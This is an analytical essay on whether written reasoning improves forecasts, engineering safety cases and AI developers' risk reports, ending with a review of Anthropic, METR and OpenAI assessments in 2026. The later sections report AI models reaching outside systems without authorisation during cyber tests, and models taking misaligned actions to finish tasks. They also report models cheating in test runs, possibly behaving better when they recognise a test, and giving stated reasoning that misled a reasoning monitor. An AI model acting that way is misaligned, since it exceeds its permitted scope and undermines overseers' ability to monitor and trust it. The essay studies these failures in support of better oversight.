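The detail that made *AI 2027* easy to grade could also have made it too persuasive. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones happen, has only an 11% chance of happening in full. Yet people often judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler claim it implies, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

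Even professional forecasters can judge a specific scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting conference how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion is only one way a suspension could happen. The invasion gave people a reason to expect the suspension, much as in the explanation effect.

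This objection applies more to the story than to its conclusion. Superhuman AI could arrive in 2027 without any of the scenario's political events, so the conclusion may be far more likely than the whole story. But readers can easily confuse the two, and the title adds to the confusion. When the scenario was published, its authors' median estimates for the arrival of such AI were later than 2027. One line stating those medians would have made this clear, and any scenario that people might use as a forecast should include one.

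### Do careful reasoners do better over decades?

Most of these forecasts are too recent to show which kinds of reasoning work over decades. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), by the software engineer Dan Luu, looks for an answer in older predictions. Luu started with a Wikipedia list of futurists and assessed those who had made predictions old enough to check. All of them had poor records. Many applied one big idea, such as the exponential growth of computing power, to subjects they knew little about, and did not seriously examine their past mistakes. The people with better records whom Luu compared them with tended to understand their subjects deeply and learn from their errors.

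That conclusion is plausible and resembles what text analysis found in the shorter-range tournaments, but the sample is weak evidence for it. Because nobody from the original list had a good record, Luu added the successful forecasters from memory. He could more easily remember successful people whose reasoning he admired than careful thinkers who had been wrong or careless ones who had been lucky. In a fairer test, researchers would choose predictors without knowing their results, then have one group rate the predictors' reasoning and another check their predictions.

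Luu's scoring also differs from accuracy in the sense used here. Futurists seldom give probabilities, so Luu had to decide whether each prediction had come true and count the successes. On that count, someone who predicts only things that are 90% likely will score far higher than someone who predicts only things that are 20% likely, even though both would be perfectly calibrated if they stated those probabilities. The usual complaint about futurists is that they present unlikely predictions as if they were likely, and Luu's review is better evidence for that complaint than for any particular way of reasoning.

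### The missing experiment

None of these projects randomly assigned people forecasting AI to either write reasons or give only numbers, and no published study seems to have done so. The XPT organisers asked all participants for rationales. *AI 2027* has no matching forecast made without written reasoning, and the futurists Luu studied chose their own methods.

LEAP could run the experiment with fairly little extra work, because it already asks a panel for new forecasts every month. It could choose half the panellists at random to give only probabilities on questions that resolve within a year, and compare their scores with those of the panellists who also write out their reasoning. A third group could think for as long as the writers do without writing anything, like the judges in Liu's experiment who waited a minute.

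The main difficulty would be the number of participants needed. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. If writing reasons had an effect that large on individuals' scores, a simple comparison would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having each person write reasons in some months and not in others would require fewer people, but those who have spent a month listing reasons against their forecasts may keep doing it in their heads in the other months.

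## Do written safety cases in engineering lead to correct judgements?

In several industries, engineers must justify their safety judgements in a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Forecasters can score at least some of their predictions within a year or two, but engineers who judge a reactor or an aircraft safe may go decades without an accident that would test their judgement. AI developers have begun to borrow the idea of safety cases, so it matters whether they lead engineers to correct judgements.

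### What a safety case contains

Suppose an engineer has to show that a new level crossing, where a road crosses a railway, is acceptably safe. A very short safety case might look like this.

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The crossing is acceptably safe for trains travelling at up to 100 km/h |
| Argument | The barriers could stay up because a sensor misses the train or because a motor jams. The signal turns green only when the barriers are down, so in either case the train stops before the crossing |
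| Evidence | Records of the search for hazards, 10,000 test runs of the signal, and measurements of braking distance |

A reviewer who saw only the test results would have to guess why they mattered. If she also has the written argument, she can ask whether the signal and the barriers share a power supply, or what happens to a car trapped between lowered barriers.

The trapped car is a hazard that the engineer never considered. Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that most safety arguments contain a step that can miss such hazards. Engineers conclude that they have dealt with every hazard because they searched adequately and dealt with all those they found. That conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, and engineers may learn this only from an accident.

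Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the company Adelard developed the idea of an explicit, structured argument, which engineers often draw as a diagram. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before they can be approved, and military contractors must keep theirs up to date throughout the contract. According to Hobbs (2015) in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, a railway standard (EN 50129) and the main automotive standard (ISO 26262) also require safety cases, as do a growing number of medical device certifiers. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that international guidance on radioactive waste recommends them.

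### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government commissioned a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), describes the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with another defence company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

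The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, that the work had produced a large amount of paper describing the aircraft as safe, when it manifestly was not.

The team had missed two serious fire risks, one from a hot duct and the other from the modification that allowed the aircraft to refuel in flight, according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* adds that the review blamed design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989, and that earlier incidents should have been treated as warnings.

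Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* show that he thought the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already assume an aircraft is safe tend to treat the search for hazards as paperwork.

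Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. An aircraft with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic fire on each flight has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 flights without one. Part of the Nimrod's record also came from before the modifications of 1979 and 1989, so it provided little evidence about the risks they introduced.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a team working with proper skill and care would have found the fire risks and prevented the accident. He had far more evidence than most people who make such claims, but he already knew which part of the aircraft to look at. The accident also can't show how often safety cases lead to wrong judgements, because there is no public inquiry when engineers find a dangerous duct while writing a safety case and prevent a crash.

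### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the best-known critic of safety cases, thinks the problem is more fundamental than careless work. She set out her argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among her main objections. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may never look for evidence that it isn't.

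The reviewer could then pick up the same bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineering mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that safety cases lead regulators to think like the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries.

The Oregon experiments give Leveson some support, because writing only a supporting reason did almost nothing to reduce overconfidence. But the participants had no colleagues or regulator to check their work. Hobbs makes the stronger claim that researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

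Peter Ladkin, replying to Rae, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. In another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. These are only impressions, and assessors would find it hard to notice a bias they share. But Ladkin's question is good, because a developer who has to prove compliance with a detailed standard also wants a particular answer. Leveson's objection counts against safety cases in particular only if some other system produces less bias, which nobody in this exchange had measured.

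The two sides also draw different lessons from the Nimrod accident. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Haddon-Cave agreed with this criticism but believed that a good safety case would have saved the aircraft.

### Looking for reasons the argument might fail

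Supporters of safety cases have responded by asking engineers to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from that evidence to the claim. In the level crossing example, one defeater is that a power cut might disable the barriers and the signal together.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording each doubt. The engineer writes down which claim or evidence it affects, why it matters, how serious it is, who raised it and what expertise they have. She also records when and where the problem could arise, what will be done about it, and what risk will remain. If she decides a power cut is too unlikely to matter, the reviewer can disagree with her. Without the card, the reviewer couldn't tell whether she had considered it.

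At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, engineers who searched for defeaters (reasons to doubt a safety argument) found some that the system's existing documentation had not detailed. This is encouraging, but the new doubts may not point to real faults. A long list of trivial doubts could also hide an important one.

Published safety arguments often leave out defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched twenty years of papers and frequently found partial safety cases that mentioned none. It had only six arguments to study, including those its own team had developed for small drones. Companies may record more defeaters in private than researchers publish.

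Independent review can fail to correct bias, as it did with the Nimrod, which had an independent adviser. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which explores using language models to review safety cases, explains why human review can be superficial. Reviewers may have to find the argument in a mass of documents, and may end up commenting mainly on its presentation. They also usually know much less about the system than its developers, who tend to forget this when they write. Such a reviewer can check that each listed hazard has a response, but will find it hard to notice that a hazard is missing.

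### Fallacies in three real safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. Two of them independently marked every step that seemed faulty, then agreed on a final list. The first case was for letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, the second for burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and the third for managing European airspace as a whole. For the two airspace cases, they reviewed only the parts drawn as diagrams. The last column of the table is calculated from their totals.

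| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies found | Found by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

(The reviewers later decided that one of the three steps that A had marked in the waste case was sound.)

Some of the flaws were serious. The argument in the whole-airspace case was that the airspace would be safe because each region would be, but it did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a neighbouring region. In the separation case, four statements were given to support the claim that there was enough evidence that the flight crew training design was valid. Three of them were only that somebody had specified parts of the training.

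The reviewers disagreed even more than the table suggests. In the separation case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were the same faulty inference in different places. B marked it every time, while A marked it four times and then stopped. If we count these as one flaw, the reviewers found 15 different flaws between them and agreed on only that one. With so little overlap, a third reviewer would probably have found more. However, A had more training in logic, neither was an expert in the subject, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an ambiguous phrase is a fallacy.

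Greenwell and colleagues examined the arguments, not the safety of the systems. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so these results don't show that any of the three conclusions was wrong. Both airspace cases were preliminary. Three cases, chosen partly because non-experts could follow them, are too few to estimate how common fallacies are in safety cases generally.

Software can't solve the problem by checking the logic. Graydon reviewed twenty papers proposing to write safety arguments partly or wholly in a formal language, and none had substantial evidence that this would help. A program given the premises that banks are next to rivers and that Desert Bank is a bank will infer that Desert Bank is next to a river, even if Desert Bank is a financial institution. None of the seven kinds of fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues found was strictly a matter of logical form, so people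 would still have to look for them.

Reviewers may also miss an error because it isn't written down. Greenwell and colleagues left wishful thinking off their list of 33 common fallacies because engineers are very unlikely to state it explicitly. That is probably true, and it makes the error in the Nimrod case hard to catch. The team had no reason to write "we assume the aircraft is safe anyway", just as the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment didn't write that the defendant's character had swayed them.

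A controlled trial could measure how many flaws reviewers catch. Researchers would plant known errors in some safety arguments and leave others sound, so that a reviewer who objected to everything would not get a perfect score. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and engineers would judge arguments with or without the list of fallacies. Nobody seems to have published results from such a trial, so it is still unclear how likely a typical reviewer is to notice a serious flaw, or whether the list would help.

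### Ten claims at 95%

Even an argument without fallacies can make a reader too confident. Suppose a safety case depends on ten independent claims all being true, and each is 95% likely. The chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95^10). A reviewer who checks the claims one by one and finds each convincing could easily be 95% sure of the whole case. To justify that confidence, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely.

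The chance that all ten claims are true changes if the claims depend on each other. If they are all true or all false together, it is 95%. If no two can be false at once, there is a 10 × 5% = 50% chance that one of them is false, so the chance that all ten are true is also 50%. However the claims are related, the chance is between 50% and 95%.

Shared evidence is a common reason for dependence. Suppose one laboratory tested all ten claims, and there is a 4% chance that faulty equipment hid that all ten are false. If each claim is still 95% likely overall, it must be about 98.96% likely when the equipment works. The chance that all ten are true is then 0.96 × 0.9896¹⁰, or about 86%. Assuming independence would make the argument look weaker than it is.

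When an argument relies on backups, the same mistake makes it look stronger than it is. Suppose the level crossing has two protections, each 95% likely to work, and either one is enough to prevent an accident. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If both depend on the same laboratory's tests, as in the previous example, the chance is about 4%, 16 times as high. Safety engineers rely heavily on backups, so they have good reason to ask what the backups have in common.

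The probability that the system is safe may be higher than 60%, because the system may be safe for other reasons even if one of the ten claims is false and the argument fails. It may also be lower, because the calculation leaves out hazards that none of the ten claims covers.

No one knows how to choose the 95% reliably, either. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* examined methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and reported little evidence that any would give trustworthy results if engineers used them. The methods' inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. The calculation here hasn't been tested in those ways either. It can show that ten fairly good claims don't make a conclusion nearly certain, but not how confident anyone should be about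 a real crossing.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Most of the evidence in favour of safety cases is the opinion of people who work with them. NASA commissioned several reviews of assurance cases, a broader term that also covers arguments about properties such as security. The first, *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015), described twelve examples from different industries and the methods for evaluating them.

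In a 2017 report, the same team asked what it means for an assurance case to "work", and identified seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases. For example, supporters say that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, make it clearer who is responsible for what, and help a company show that it took due care. Habli and colleagues, who list the claims, point out that the report relied entirely on published literature and interviews in which people described their own experience.

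None of the seven claims is about whether systems with assurance cases have fewer accidents, or whether assessors judge them more accurately. At least two, those on responsibility and due care, are about accountability. Practitioners may well be right about both, but a company could show that it had taken due care over an aircraft that was still unsafe.

There are many formal methods for assessing whether a safety case's claims are true, but researchers know little about their use in practice. So Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, studied how practitioners decide whether to believe those claims.

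Case histories are more concrete, but they support both sides. Supporters can cite large projects that used safety cases successfully, though Habli and colleagues describe these accounts as little more than detailed anecdotes. Critics can cite the failed safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. None of these examples shows what would have happened if the engineers had spent the same time and money differently.

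That comparison matters because a safety case almost certainly has some effect, even if it only uses up money. The £400,000 spent on the Nimrod safety case could have paid for a lot of inspections. Some critics would rather have engineers follow detailed standards for each industry, but Habli and colleagues note that researchers haven't established the effectiveness of most other safety activities either. They call the evidence for safety cases weak, but they distinguish this from evidence that safety cases don't work.

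Habli and colleagues outline a study comparing three ways of justifying the safety of aircraft software: a structured safety case, a table of hazards, and the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. They suggest the study might find that a more rigorous argument makes little difference to a conventional braking system but reduces incidents with software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. They doubt managers would pay to do the same safety work twice, and think detailed observation of real projects is more practical.

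Accidents are also too rare to make a good measure. Suppose a type of system has one accident in every 1,000 years of operation, and safety cases halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 46,000 years of operation with safety cases and as many without, which means following more than 9,000 systems in each group for five years. Habli and colleagues instead propose counting all safety events caused by software over five years, and checking earlier whether the engineers understand the hazards better.

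## Have written safety assessments of AI systems held up?

Decades may pass before an accident tests an engineering safety case, but some AI developers' safety cases were partly tested within months. In 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI got into outside organisations' computer systems during security testing, after both companies had published documents about their models' risks.

### What developers publish

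Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases, mainly to assess the model's capabilities, including dangerous ones. It also writes risk reports under the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), covers all of Anthropic's models, including those only its staff can use, and the safeguards around them. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

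In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk that a model would sabotage an organisation using it as "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk that models would help individuals or small groups make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk that models would help better-resourced groups make new kinds of these weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from AI that automates scientific research as "very low".

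These documents resemble the safety cases that engineers write. Researchers are debating what safety cases for advanced AI should look like, for example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic (2025) piloted the format in a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the pilot's lead author called it the first example from a leading developer that could reasonably count as a safety case about losing control of a misaligned AI, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions. No decision depended on the pilot, because Anthropic had judged that Opus 4 was not capable enough for its policy to call for such an argument. OpenAI also adopted the term in a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

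### From a staff survey to "very low"

In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. The worry was that an AI able to do research by itself could speed up a technical field enough to upset the balance of power between nations, or could cause a catastrophe if it had dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields because it understands AI research best. It argued that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

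Anthropic's usual tests could no longer show that the model was incapable of doing an entry-level researcher's job, because it did too well on most of them. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The survey asked whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given worrying answers. It concluded that they had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

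One of several problems METR found with the survey was that its most reassuring option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was 0.1% would both have chosen it, so even unanimous answers could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people give any percentage.

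Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, even though some of the reassuring answers may have been mistaken too if people had misread the question. METR considered this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. A Delphi panel would also have shown the five people's reasons to the other 11, some of whom might have become more worried.

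METR also thought the survey's wording could have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the most important question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR would have doubted the answers even with neutral wording, because its own experiments on software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

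The argument had other gaps that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic did not explicitly justify treating AI research as an early warning for fields such as biology, and it considered only full automation. METR pointed out that progress could still become dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose what to study. This scenario resembles the driver trapped between the barriers of the level crossing, because a reviewer could check all the evidence in the argument and still not come across it.

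METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It still agreed with the rating, because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research and because nobody had credibly reported the model doing so in months of public use. The rating may well have been right, but the published argument gave readers little reason to believe it.

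### What the reviews changed

The review corrected a false statement. One of the five people Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and wrote a second version of its review that removed one significant and one minor issue but left the rating at "very low".

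METR had reached a similar verdict a few weeks earlier on a separate report about whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users. The table shows METR's assessment of the report's four main claims and conclusion, from *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| Anthropic's claim | Problems with the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Significant | Mostly |
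| Tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | None or minor | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant | Yes |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant | Yes |

METR's uncertainty about whether the model could hide its goals matters because a clean test result is strong evidence only if the tests would usually catch a model with dangerous goals. If there is a 2% chance before testing that a model has such goals, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.2% when the tests would catch such a model 90% of the time, but only to about 1% when they would catch it half the time. METR feared that models recognise when they are being tested and behave better. It also knew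 of milder misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught. In METR's own measurements, for example, Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR had not run or checked the two models in identical ways.

METR also criticised the lack of falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. Anthropic revised the report within three weeks, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic should say more clearly, and preferably in testable form, what abilities sabotage would require. METR's remaining objections did not change the rating either.

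Anthropic resolved some of the issues by privately supplying more information. This is a benefit of review, but the extra information can also reveal new problems. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological flaws and probably overstated the model's ability to misbehave unnoticed. That made METR slightly less worried about the result and slightly more worried about mistakes in the other experiments.

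Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review. Such a veto would normally be a reason to suspect that only favourable reviews are published, but Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was conducting these reviews, so outsiders would probably have noticed if one had not been published. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

The reviews were also slow compared with the pace of AI development. METR began reviewing the section on automated research on 6 March and published its findings on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor the review covered.

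Both reviews improved the documents without changing the conclusions. METR could judge the conclusions partly because it had its own test results, whereas the reviewer of an audit memo sees only the evidence the writer thought relevant. METR also wrote an assessment of its own, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risks from misaligned AI agents used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated.

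### The incidents at Anthropic

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth. Anthropic (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left them connected. Its assessment describes two failings: the models tended to misread evidence that the systems they had reached were real, and they were willing to risk harm to complete a task.

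Anthropic had written about the second failing beforehand, in an April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. It said it had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but did not believe this significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful actions. A later model, Claude Mythos 5, took harmful actions against real systems. Anthropic now says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of such known failings can be. It had identified the weakness but underestimated its possible consequences, so its April judgement comes about as close as any claim in these documents to having been proved wrong.

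The incidents do not refute the broader claim that the models lack dangerous goals of their own. According to Anthropic, each model worked alone on its assigned task and did not try to hide what it was doing. METR is investigating the incidents independently, so that account may change. None of the incidents came near the kind of catastrophe rated in the February report, which had no separate category for cyberattacks.

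The fourth incident predates the February documents. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that Anthropic and METR were about to assess. METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Its description of public use was accurate, since the January incident happened in a test, but nobody at either organisation seems to have known about the incident. Anthropic found it only in August, among transcripts that its first search, covering about 141,000, had missed. Having no known incidents is much weaker evidence of safety when nobody has searched the records.

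Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a test using a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added one, which will help with similar cases, but it expects that other gaps remain.

### When a model's reasons mislead the reviewer

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was also wrong. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It based this on the reasoning the models produced before acting, in which they repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation.

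Anthropic later checked this by changing the evidence the model saw and running it again from the same point. This is the same kind of test as changing the politician's name to see whether a forecast changes. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the systems were simulated, stronger signs that they were real should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements about them.

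A new automated monitor that reads models' reasoning made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested whether it would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards, including one that blocks dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught that incident. Checking what a model does seems a safer way to catch such incidents than relying on its explanation.

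### A safeguard that was switched off

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure in its second risk report, published on 14 August. The February report had listed filters that block dangerous biological content among the protections on the company's more capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), those filters were not working from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges.

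Here the written safeguard existed, but it did not cover everyone who used the models. The February report also omitted the risk, because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms. A reviewer of the report could have asked whether the filters were good enough, but could have discovered that some traffic bypassed them only with access to the company's systems or by happening to ask about it.

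Anthropic had another model search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the models. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February rating for this risk from very low to low. It was right to do so, because the gap in its safeguards was a risk even if nobody exploited it, and the February assessment had been mistaken.

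Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the August report also raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had chosen the higher rating because it was more uncertain. In METR's reviews, by contrast, the arguments had changed but the ratings had not. Real incidents seem to have affected Anthropic's ratings more than criticism of its reasoning did, although this comparison rests on very few cases.

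Many of Anthropic's arguments in August rest on the assumption that the company would probably notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replied that Anthropic had failed to notice about 141,000 test runs with unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. This is a strong objection. Anthropic can answer that it has since improved its monitoring, but it tested the new monitors on incidents it already understood, and future problems may differ from those.

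No outside reviewer had examined the August report when it came out. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy commits it only to "work towards" regular outside review. The trust that can demand such a review had not demanded one. Anthropic instead gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but warned that part of it was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair and published it, but did not fully address it in the text.

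Mythos 5, the reviewer, had access to far more information than an ordinary outsider, and some of its criticisms were useful. But its review is hard to treat as independent, because it was assessing a document about its own safety and was the model whose reasoning Anthropic found most misleading in the incidents.

### OpenAI's incident

OpenAI had foreseen part of its problem. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the company was already planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, and was preparing stronger cybersecurity defences.

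OpenAI's published risk process covered unreleased models less fully than released ones. The Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It applied the process to externally deployed models, but to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. In July, an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing. The framework therefore either barely covered the incident or did not cover it. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law, so a gap in the newer document does not prove that the company had ignored the risk.

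OpenAI's response suggests that the main failure was in containment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and tightened their network access and permissions. The company also paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began rewriting its safety rules. An assessment can be right that a model is capable of serious cyberattacks and still fail to prevent one if the test environment is less secure than the people running it think.

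### Why "very low" is hard to score

None of these events shows whether "very low" was accurate, because nobody said what probability it meant. Suppose one assessor gives a 10% chance of a certain kind of incident in the next year, and another gives 1%. An incident would favour the first assessor by ten to one, but a year without one would favour the second by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to one. It would take about 24 years without an incident to cancel out the evidence from a single incident.

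Smaller probabilities are even harder to tell apart. A company would need about 254 quiet periods in a row for the evidence to favour an estimate of 0.1% over one of 1% by ten to one. With a risk report every four months, that would take about 85 years. The models would also have to stay the same throughout, but Anthropic's most capable model changed at least once between its first two reports.

METR's remark about quiet weeks therefore combines two kinds of evidence. A month without a catastrophe favours an annual risk of 1% over one of 10% by only about 1.008 to one, because a catastrophe in any given month is unlikely even at the higher risk. But METR also relied on the lack of dramatic new demonstrations of what Opus 4.6 could do, which is much better evidence. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody would have shown the model automating research within a month if it could. A month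 without such a demonstration then favours the view that it can't by five to one.

A verbal label without a stated range doesn't allow even these modest tests. If "very low" means below 5%, an incident reflects badly on the assessment but is quite possible, whereas if it means below 0.01%, an incident comes close to refuting the assessment. US intelligence agencies at least write down what they mean by words like "unlikely", though the ranges are wide.

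Anthropic used its own risk labels inconsistently. The February summary table rates automated research "very low", but a sentence shortly after it calls the risks in all four categories "low". This may have confused readers. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) says that automated research "stays" at low in August, although the February table rated it "very low".

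The thresholds have changed too. Anthropic used to ask whether a model could "significantly help" people make new biological or chemical weapons. By August it was asking whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new threshold may be better, but a model that crossed the old one might not cross it. Anyone comparing the two reports has to check whether a lower risk rating reflects a real drop in risk or just the narrower definition.

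It also matters whether a probability refers to one run or many, because a model can be very unlikely to cause harm in any one run but almost certain to cause it in at least one of them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and the three incidents it found involved six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, which most people would call very unlikely. But if each of the 141,000 runs had that chance independently, the chance of at least one incident would be over 99%. The runs were not really independent, since four of the six involved attacks on the same target, but the general point holds.

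Better records would help turn such claims into forecasts. US congressman Casar (2026) asked Anthropic how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised environment, and complained that the company had not answered. Without that number, outsiders have no base rate for even minor escapes. Anthropic could publish it alongside a forecast of the next year's figure, which readers could later score.

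### Putting numbers into the argument

Anthropic took a step towards a numerical model of risk in its August report, which defines misalignment risk as expected catastrophic harm. For each type of misalignment, as thezvi describes, Anthropic splits the risk into three factors:

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

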